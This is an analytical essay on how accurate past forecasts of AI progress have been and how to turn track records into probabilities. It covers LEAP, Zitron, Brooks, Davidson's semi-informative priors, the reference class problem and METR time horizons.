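| LEAP's median expert | August to September 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | After joining LEAP in August 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

The LEAP question was the easiest to satisfy, because its condition would also be met if AI "substantially" assisted a human mathematician. The panel's figure for 2030 was 20%, according to Aigazine.

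In September 2026, OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force. By late November, mathematicians working with AI had also settled the case without an outside force. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November using the company's internal Claude models. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) says that AI now produces research-level proofs at a pace and cost that would have seemed implausible a few years ago.

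The researchers had expected to wait 29 years or so and waited 21 months. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies that they gave about a 4% probability to a solution that early:

1 − 0.5^(1.75 ÷ 29.5) ≈ 4%

LEAP's forecast of 20% by 2030, treated the same way, also gives about 4% for the first year. One miss at those odds could be bad luck, but on 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open problems besides Navier–Stokes.

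Specialists in the problems were as surprised as the AI researchers. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' reactions from the days after the October announcement. Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the model had used one of his favourite tricks on two unrelated problems.

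Todd gives two reasons for his error. He had expected a large gap between solving hard problems whose answers somebody already knows, as in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, progress is closer to steady doubling than to a steady gain in points, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecast that keeps adding the same number of points will soon be too low.

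### Which group came closest

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

Other evidence supports the first part of this ranking. Superforecasters also did worse than people who followed AI closely in Steinhardt's exercise and on the AI questions of the 2022 tournament. The difference has been smaller on LEAP, where the two groups usually give similar answers. When they disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress.

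The rest calls for caution. Todd was scoring himself along with everyone else, partly on loose statements from his own article. He counts about three of those as on track and three or four as too slow. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his range and two were much too low. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that nearly everyone was too slow suits his case. Also, most of his examples concern benchmarks or revenue, where AI has done best.

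His verdict on company leaders is also generous, because a promise to deliver a technology in six months has failed if delivery takes 18. Someone trying to guess what AI will do in two years may reasonably prefer these leaders' forecasts to those of a panel that is wrong by decades, but someone deciding whether to hire staff next spring may not.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research, did well by Todd's account. Events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, though in September 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, more than the $38 billion the scenario gave its leading company. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and METR's guess that AI caused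 some 80% of the speed-up. If both are right, AI was accelerating research by an amount that *AI 2027* had not expected until five months later. Lifland and his colleagues, who include the scenario's writers, called this "very unexpected". METR's range for the pace was wide, however, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

### Named people on both sides

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and has a popular newsletter and podcast arguing that the AI boom is empty. Luu chose him for *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and its profit rose from $69 billion to $83 billion. Google's parent company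 and Microsoft also grew by double-digit percentages.

*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reprints more of Luu's list. Zitron expected Cursor, which makes a programming tool, to sell at a fire-sale price and thought even $10 billion was implausible. It sold for $60 billion in 2026. He also said the AI bubble would burst no later than the second quarter of 2026, but AI companies' revenue was still rising in July. He was wrong about the past too when he wrote in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

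Luu says he owns AI shares mainly through index funds and has no particular stake in the outcome. He has long thought that people underestimate how many jobs AI could take over, which may influence his choice of target. He found few clear failures among Zitron's predictions after November 2025, because most were either impossible to test or not yet due. One was that language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" once you remove the "insane financialization". OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed three times that, but Zitron can always answer that the financialization is still there.

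Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, points out that people far more qualified than Zitron have raised sober concerns about AI companies' spending and valuations. Zitron's record is little evidence for or against those concerns, because the companies could fail to earn back what they have spent even if every date he predicted was wrong.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, has been right about some claims and badly wrong about others. He was right to doubt Elon Musk's forecasts. In 2020 Musk said that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In April 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the next year, and would be within two years. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars that it wouldn't. In January 2026 Musk put the date at the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest,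 a year or two later than his 2020 deadline. But Marcus was wrong about mathematics. When Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon do mathematics at this level, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", and AI did it 14 months after the prediction.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. The AI Forecast Ledger counts the 90% forecast as a miss. In October 2025 Amodei said AI was already writing that share of code inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. He had not said in March whose code he meant, and listeners naturally took him to mean the world's. In May 2025 he warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That forecast is open until 2030.

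Rodney Brooks's list of predictions of 1 January 2018 is probably the fairest individual record, because he published it all at once and predicted both what would happen and what wouldn't. He marked each entry as happening "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050.

| Brooks's entry | His date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People reach orbit on an American rocket | 2019 to 2021 | Right (SpaceX, 2020) |
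| A second American company does the same | By 2022 | Late (Boeing, 2024) |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Debatable |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major American city | No earlier than 2032 | Wrong (Waymo, San Francisco, 2024) |
| A robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |
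| Regular hyperloop service between two cities | Not before 2050 | Open |

Language models became the next big thing at about the right time, but they are a form of deep learning. The taxi entry was a serious mistake for a roboticist whose main subject is how long machines take to leave the laboratory, even though Waymo staff still advise stuck cars remotely. Many of his other "no earlier than" dates have held, but they should get limited credit until the dates arrive.

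### Jobs, growth and everyday use

Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. They overestimated the growth of computing power and of the research literature and, to a lesser extent, AI's economic indicators. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

Predictions of quick changes to working life have mostly been too early. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI agents may join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produced. The Ledger counts this as a miss, though Mullins's team would have excluded it because of the word "may". As of October 2026, according to Todd, AI had produced no large effect on GDP or employment. Most forecasters had expected this, including Todd, who wrote that most of the economy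 would carry on as normal for a while.

The hiring of beginners may be an exception. People with up to a year of experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in both 2019 and 2023. By late 2025 their share had fallen to 7%, and the median expert on LEAP's panel expected it to stay near 7% until 2040. Some panelists blamed AI and others blamed the economy.

Besides underestimating what AI can do, forecasters have underestimated how much people use it, at least by some measures. AI companies' revenue beat the forecasts in both the AI Digest survey and LEAP, and so did the share of work done with AI. The predictions that came too early were about larger effects, such as fewer jobs, faster growth or public alarm. A firm can pay for an AI model within a week, but it may take years to reorganise its work around one, and only then would the effects on output and employment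 show up in national statistics. Revenue could also be a misleading measure of use if, as some critics suspect, managers are buying AI that their staff don't need.

| What people forecast | Usual direction of error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and mathematics | Too slow | MATH, the olympiad, FrontierMath, Millennium Prize problems |
| Revenue and use at work | Too slow | AI Digest survey, LEAP |
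| Jobs, output and public concern | Too fast where people promised large effects | Altman's agents, Hinton's radiologists, concern about technology |
| Dates from company leaders | Too fast | Musk, Amodei |

### How many surprises were there?

Many forecasts underestimated the speed of progress for the same reason. A few companies trained general models on more data with more computing power, and the models improved at mathematics, programming and reading at the same time. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all measure one underlying ability.

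The 2022 tournament shows how much this matters. If its four AI results were independent, the probability that each group gave to all four together would be

- experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.2%
- superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.003%

and the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If all four results came from a single cause, they amount to roughly one observation, and the ratio is only between 2 and 4 to 1, depending on which test we use. The truth is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower figure.

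AI progress seems to have surprised forecasters two or three times over the whole period. First, language models got much better at school and university tests between 2021 and 2023. From late 2024, models that reason step by step before answering brought a second, faster run of progress. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether this faster trend would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between it and the old one. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 could count as a third surprise or as a continuation of the second.

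Forecasters also learned between these episodes. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had just seen o3, and their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly good. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025. Forecasters expected AI to progress too slowly in two or three episodes in five years, and we can't be sure they will do so again. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament settles in 2030, including how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work and how much of America's GDP comes from software and information services.

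## How a track record is turned into a probability

A failure rate describes past predictions. It doesn't by itself show how much a new prediction should change someone's estimate of whether the technology will arrive, because a prediction can be informative even if the speaker has a terrible record, or uninformative even if the record is excellent.

### What a confident claim adds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that inventors propose 1,000 technologies and 100 of them (10%) arrive within twenty years. Experts call 30% of those 100 and 60% of the other 900 "impossible". Promoters say 80% of the 100 and 40% of the 900 are "coming soon".

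| | Arrive within twenty years | Don't arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposed technologies | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Experts say "impossible" | 30 | 540 | 570 |
| Promoters say "within twenty years" | 80 | 360 | 440 |

Over the twenty years, 30 of the 570 denials (5%) and 360 of the 440 promises (82%) turn out wrong. In this example a denial and a promise are equally informative, even though these rates make the experts look far better informed than the promoters.

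This is easier to see in odds, which compare the cases where something happens with the cases where it doesn't. Before anyone speaks, the odds that a technology will arrive are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. For a technology that promoters have promised, they are 80 to 360, or 2 to 9. For one that experts have called impossible, they are 30 to 540, or 1 to 18. A promise doubles the odds and a denial halves them. The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule:

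odds after the claim = odds before × (share of arrivals that get the claim ÷ share of non-arrivals that get it)

The factor is 80% ÷ 40% = 2 for a promise and 30% ÷ 60% = ½ for a denial. A promise raises the probability from 10% to 18%, and a denial lowers it to 5%. If a technology gets both a promise and a denial, and the two groups' errors are unrelated, the factors cancel and the probability stays at 10%.

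The gap between the failure rates comes from how few technologies arrive. If we leave the experts and promoters exactly as they are and change only that share, the failure rates can even swap places:

| Share of technologies that arrive | Denials that fail | Promises that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 82% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 5% |

Most scored lists contain only promised technologies, so nobody can work out the factor from them. That would also take a list of technologies nobody promised, to show how often those arrived anyway. Kahn and Wiener's book comes closest to providing both, because it sorts its items into likely and unlikely ones. By Albright's count, about 45 of the 100 "very likely" innovations arrived in time, giving odds of 45 to 55. At most five of the 35 unlikely ones had even partly arrived, giving odds of 5 to 30. The odds for the first group were about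 five times as good, but this figure is rough because different people scored the two groups.

### Which claims deserve more weight

Real claims can change the odds by much more than a factor of two, or hardly at all. Expertise helps if it lets the speaker distinguish technologies that will arrive from those that won't. If experts called 6% of the technologies that later arrived "impossible", and 60% of the rest, their "impossible" would cut the odds by a factor of ten, lowering a 10% probability to about 1%. Expertise in an existing method may not help experts make this distinction. For example, Rutherford's knowledge of charged particles did not help him foresee fission.

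A financial interest makes a promise less informative, because a company that needs investors will promise its technology whether or not it will work. If such companies promise 95% of the technologies that arrive and 90% of those that don't, a promise raises the probability of arrival only from 10% to 10.5%. By the same reasoning, we should take a company seriously when it tells its investors that its product will be two years late. Sceptics can have a financial interest too, if people pay to hear them call the technology a fraud.

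The probability of success also depends on the reason given for a denial. A valid proof that covers the case reduces it to zero, whoever offers it. Complaints about cost are much weaker evidence, since people make them about nearly everything new. If critics call 50% of successful technologies and 70% of unsuccessful ones too expensive, the complaint lowers the probability of success from 10% to about 7%. A speaker's record matters less when they give an argument that others can check, as Newcomb did about aeroplanes.

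Agreement among experts is hard to weigh because they may not have reached their views independently. If five experts independently conclude that something can't be done, and each conclusion halves the odds that it can, the odds fall by a factor of 32 and the probability drops from 10% to 0.3%. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the probability drops only to 5%.

### Sceptics who are always right

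Some sceptics say no to everything. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) describes a security guard in a building that hardly anybody wants to rob. He checks every noise, and it is always the wind, so eventually he stops checking. If he hears 100 noises a year and robbers come once in ten years, he is right 999 times out of 1,000 by assuming that every noise is the wind. But following that rule takes no judgement, and he misses the robbers he was hired to catch.

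Alexander also describes a futurist who dismisses every announced breakthrough. He has an excellent record, because most announced breakthroughs come to little. But he dismisses 100% of the technologies that arrive and 100% of those that don't, so the factor is 1 and his opinion doesn't change the odds. Alexander warns that several experts who all follow such a rule can create false confidence, because the public sees a consensus and assumes they have looked into the matter when they have only applied the rule.

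*Rock is Strong*, a reply to the essay, points out that people like such rules because the rock is often enough for anyone who only wants an answer that is almost always right. Someone who has no time to study fusion can reasonably assume that next year's announcement will come to nothing, but the rule does not work for people who have to prepare for the exception.

The rock also gives us a baseline for judging other sceptics. In the example of the 1,000 technologies, the rock's constant answer of "impossible" would be wrong 10% of the time, and the experts are wrong 5% of the time. The experts deserve credit for that improvement, not for being right 95% of the time. The opposite rule, promising everything, would be wrong 90% of the time. The promoters do a little better, at 82%.

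One way to tell a well-informed sceptic from an automatic one is to check whether they have also predicted that some things would happen, as Brooks did in his 2018 list. Someone who has only ever said no may still be well informed, but we can't tell that from their record.

### Laplace's rule of succession

We can also estimate a probability without asking anyone's opinion, from nothing but how long people have tried and failed. The oldest method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then

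(N + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

as if we had seen two extra days at the start, one with a sunrise and one without. This is his *rule of succession*. For a technology that nobody has managed to build in n years of trying, it gives a chance of success next year of 1 ÷ (n + 2).

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to a demanding definition of AGI: programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and no more expensively. He counted from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave 64 years of failure by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

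He rejected this result because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of work and 91% in the first ten, a bolder forecast than any Simon and Newell made. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year chance to 99%, and counting in two-year periods lowers it to 83%.

Davidson is therefore suspicious of a popular shortcut based on the same rule, which is to assume that something will probably go on for about as long as it already has. Someone who reasoned this way about a month-old building would expect it to be gone in another month. But we know that most buildings last longer, and that ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year.

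### Davidson's first-trial probability

His remedy is to replace Laplace's 50% with a lower *first-trial probability*, p, which is the chance of success in the first year of serious work. He chooses it by looking at other technologies, and he calls the result "semi-informative" because it uses that general knowledge but nothing about how AI works. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

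1 ÷ (1/p + n)

With p = ½ this is Laplace's rule. To get the chance of success within the next m years, we multiply the chances of failing in each of them. Nearly everything in the product cancels, and subtracting what is left from 1 gives

m ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m)

By the end of 2026, seventy years have passed since the Dartmouth workshop. If we assume that nobody has yet built AGI in Davidson's sense, the chance that somebody will do so in the next ten years, with p = 1/300, is

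10 ÷ (300 − 1 + 70 + 10) = 10 ÷ 379 ≈ 2.6%

Here is the same calculation for other values of p, along with the ten-year chance that each would have given at the start:

| First-trial probability | Chance within ten years, as of 1956 | Chance within ten years, after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |

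When every technology had a known 1% chance a year, we learned nothing about that chance by waiting. Here nobody knows the chance, so each year without success lowers our estimate of it. Seventy such years lower the estimate a great deal for someone who expected success at once, but hardly at all for someone who expected to wait centuries.

According to Davidson, researchers' long failure to build AGI can't justify a very low probability that it will arrive soon, though people often argue that it does. Anyone who gives AGI a 1% chance in the next decade on these grounds must have thought in 1956 that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures are also only weak evidence that AGI is impossible. If we start with a 20% probability that it is impossible, and use p = 1/300 otherwise, 64 years of failure raise that probability only to 23%.

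### Where p comes from

Nearly everything depends on p, and Davidson took it from four reference classes:

| Reference class | What it suggests for p | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative view, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
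| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he listed 11 achievements, which took a median of 75 years. All of them succeeded, so the list suffers from survivorship bias, which he acknowledges and says he tried to adjust for. The second class works as a check, because if p were high for every ambitious project, we should expect far more transformative inventions each decade than we get.

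The figure for conjectures comes from AI Impacts, which looked at how long mathematicians had taken to settle famous open problems. It is based on work done by people, so it became a poor guide to the future when OpenAI announced hundreds of solutions in October 2026. Any base rate can go out of date when the method of doing the work changes.

Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for p, with 1/300 as his best guess. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak and says someone could reasonably choose numbers that differ from his by a factor of three or more.

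### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as one trial. He took 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research since 1930, as normal. Judging by the number of published papers, AI research was growing at about 11% a year, which makes roughly two and a half times as many trials. The 64 years up to 2020 then count as about 160 ordinary years, and the 16 years up to 2036 count as about 40. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

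40 ÷ (299 + 160 + 40) ≈ 8%

compared with 4% if we count calendar years. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances, so two and a half times as many trials only doubles the answer.

He also counted increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system. He expected that power to grow very quickly because computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it. The chance of AGI by 2036 came to 7% if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

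Other versions drew on biology. One assumed an even chance of AGI by the time a system had used as much computation as a human brain does in its first thirty years. Another set that point at the far larger amount of computation done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. It began counting only once AI systems had used enough computation to run something like a human brain for two weeks, which made most of the early failures irrelevant. Including these versions raised his central estimate for computing to 15%.

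| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are all chances of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from 2020. To combine them, Davidson assigned an initial weight of 30% to each way of counting and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions under which AGI by 2020 had been most likely. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious choices gave 1% and 5%, and bolder ones gave 18% and 35%.

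### Objections

The choice of 1956 looks arbitrary, since people were trying to reduce rational thought to symbols by about 1650, and computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable only around 2000. Davidson replies that the date matters little if p is low. With p = 1/300 and calendar years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.8% if we count from 2000, 4.2% from 1956 and 2.3% from 1650. It falls to 0.2% if we count from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When he weighted each year by how much progress it contained, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 140 to 220 modern ones, and the chance was about 3%. His reply is less convincing when p is high. With p = 1/50, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from 12% to 19%.

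A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the model that Epoch AI published in 2022, goes further, calling the model useless and saying that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" at all. Nothing in the history of AI looks like a series of separate yearly attempts, each with the same chance of success. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. He also tried models in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs. When he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%, the probability for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred. These models make early success less likely and so leave more of the 25% for later. If we also expect AGI to take longer overall because it has many parts, the probability could fall instead.

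A more serious problem is that p comes from a reference class, so the model moves the disagreement to the choice of class without resolving it. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* notes that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and highly accurate forecasts ten years ahead. Davidson answers a similar objection by saying that p should be lower for goals that no serious field is pursuing, and that some projects deserve an earlier start date or a higher probability of being impossible. An alchemist's attempts to turn lead into gold would call for all three adjustments. The adjustments are sensible, but the model's user has to decide how large to make them. Davidson suggested testing the method on a list of things that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century. That would be a proper test, but his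 report does not include one.

Davidson's model also deliberately ignores what AI can do. He asked what would be reasonable for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much research and computing had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. That person would not know whether AI had beaten the world chess champion or solved a Millennium Prize problem. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his short-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. He calculated that if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%. He meant these figures as a starting point, to adjust using other evidence.

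Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. The 2.6% probability for the next ten years equals odds of 10 to 369. If AI's recent progress is twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the probability rises to 5%. If it is ten times as likely, the probability is 21%, and if it is fifty times as likely, 58%. Nobody has a list of past technologies from which to measure that factor, so two people can agree about the seventy years of failure and still disagree about the next ten. If a company head promises AGI because of this year's test results, and we have already adjusted for those results, the promise adds very little because it mostly repeats the same evidence.

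## How the choice of comparison cases changes the date of transformative AI

Davidson's estimate depended on which past technologies he compared AI with. Any estimate based on past cases has this weakness, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*. Every event belongs to many classes, and its probability can differ in each.

The logician John Venn illustrated the problem in *The Logic of Chance* with invented statistics about Madeira. In his example, living there harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should go. We could look for statistics on Englishmen with consumption, but Smith also has an age, an occupation and a family history, and as we add details the class shrinks until it contains only him. AI raises the same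 difficulty, since the more closely we match its features, the fewer past technologies remain for comparison.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects every theory of probability that gives real guidance. Many philosophers had thought it affected only frequentists, who define a probability as a share of the cases in a class. But someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, for example, still has to decide which facts about Smith to base the belief on. Hájek's solution is to make every probability relative to a condition, so Smith can have one chance of benefiting as an Englishman and another as a consumptive, and neither is his "true" chance. He concedes that this doesn't tell Smith which of the two to act on.

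Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once. Transformative AI is an individual case, and they argue that the tools can't solve the problem for those.

### Inside and outside views

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague how similar teams had done, and the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. An estimate based on the details of a project is now called the *inside view*, and one based on similar projects is called the *outside view*.

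In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how to forecast advanced AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson compared it with the few times the world economy began to grow much faster, such as with the arrival of farming and of industry. Yudkowsky thought these had too little in common with a machine that could improve its own design. He accepts that the "outside view", which forecasts from similar past cases, works when there are a dozen cases that resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. For a forecast twenty years ahead, he argues, there are so many possible classes of comparison that choosing one amounts to assuming the answer. He dismisses such arguments as "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's comparison with one of its own.

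Hanson replied that a theory nobody has tested on familiar cases is a poor guide to an unfamiliar one. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust a reference class that someone picked for its conclusion, but it doesn't make the inside view reliable. Kahneman's colleagues knew their own project very well and still underestimated how long it would take.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, complains in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people now use the term for almost anything. He had heard people apply it to trends, expert surveys, averages of several methods, and suspicion of ideas that sound like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worries that the label gives other methods undeserved credit from the good reputation of reference class forecasting, and he asks people to name the method they are using. One reviewer of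 the essay thought he went too far, because the distinction between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms is useful. But the reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's comparison an “outside view” had made it sound stronger than it was.

People who argue about when transformative AI will arrive mostly use six kinds of comparison.

### Past predictions of human-level AI

Doubters usually start by comparing today's AI predictions with past ones that failed. Of the 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, 15 had passed their dates by 2012, and all 15 had failed. Laplace's rule of succession would therefore give the next prediction a 1 in 17 chance, or about 6%, of coming true. This record is a reason to expect transformative AI later than people now predict, but it can't be used to estimate a date.

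Comparing today's AI forecasts with past ones is appealing because earlier forecasters such as Simon and Newell were also experts who had just seen striking progress. But all 15 predictions failed for the same reason, that nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so they are closer to one observation than to 15. Someone in 1902 who judged predictions of the aeroplane by earlier failures would have dismissed them all, a year before the Wright brothers flew.

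Doubters can fairly answer that the record is still a reason to distrust confident dates, and that company leaders have recently kept missing theirs. This justifies giving such promises less weight, but it doesn't show how long AI will take.

### Technologies on complete forecast lists

If AI is a typical technology from the complete lists, a forecast that it will arrive by a date more than ten years away has a 14% to 45% chance of coming true. These lists avoid survivorship bias.

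AI fits several groups of past forecasts, which came true at different rates. About 80% of the computing and communication items on Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" list came true in time. But Kahn and Wiener put "true" AI on their "less likely" list, where at most five of the 25 items had at least partly arrived by 2000. A forecaster who treats AI as ordinary computing will use a success rate of about 80%, while one who treats it as a long shot will use 20% or less.

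One way to choose among the lists is to use the one whose test of success is closest to that for transformative AI, which has to change the economy. Funk's list is the only one that required large sales, and its success rate was 12%. But a $10 billion market is tiny compared with the economic change that transformative AI would have to cause.

### Technologies that spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electricity did not bring American factories large gains in productivity until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow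 of work.

Steam and the microprocessor also took a long time to pay off. Here are the rough delays, along with the date each would imply if we start AI's clock with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022:

| Technology | In use from | Large productivity gains | Delay | Same delay for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's steam engine | 1770s | 1850s | 80 years | About 2102 |
| Electric power | 1882 | 1920s | 40 years | About 2062 |
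| Microprocessor | 1971 | Mid-1990s | 25 years | About 2047 |

This class fits the definition of transformative AI better than most because it includes when a technology's effects arrived, as well as when it was invented. It has also been accurate so far, since AI had produced no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026.

But three cases are a small sample, and the delays got shorter each time. AI also needs no new wiring, because people can use it on computers they already own, and it might help firms with the reorganisation that took factory owners so long. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI is different from using it for much of one's work, and that rules and testing slow adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous. At the end of 2025, 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help, which supports their view for now.

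### Measured trends in AI

People who expect transformative AI soon often start from METR's time horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, the number of months until models reach a horizon of H hours is

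doubling time × log₂(H ÷ 27)

The table gives the resulting dates at the current rate and at METR's older estimate of seven months:

| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten working years | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |

Even large measurement errors hardly change these dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would shift the dates by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months.

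Early in 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* put the trend's growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and said this suggested a median wait of three years for AGI. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

It is much less clear what the time horizons mean. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute ones. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the trend's earlier growth was easier than it looked.

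METR's tasks also mostly have answers that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

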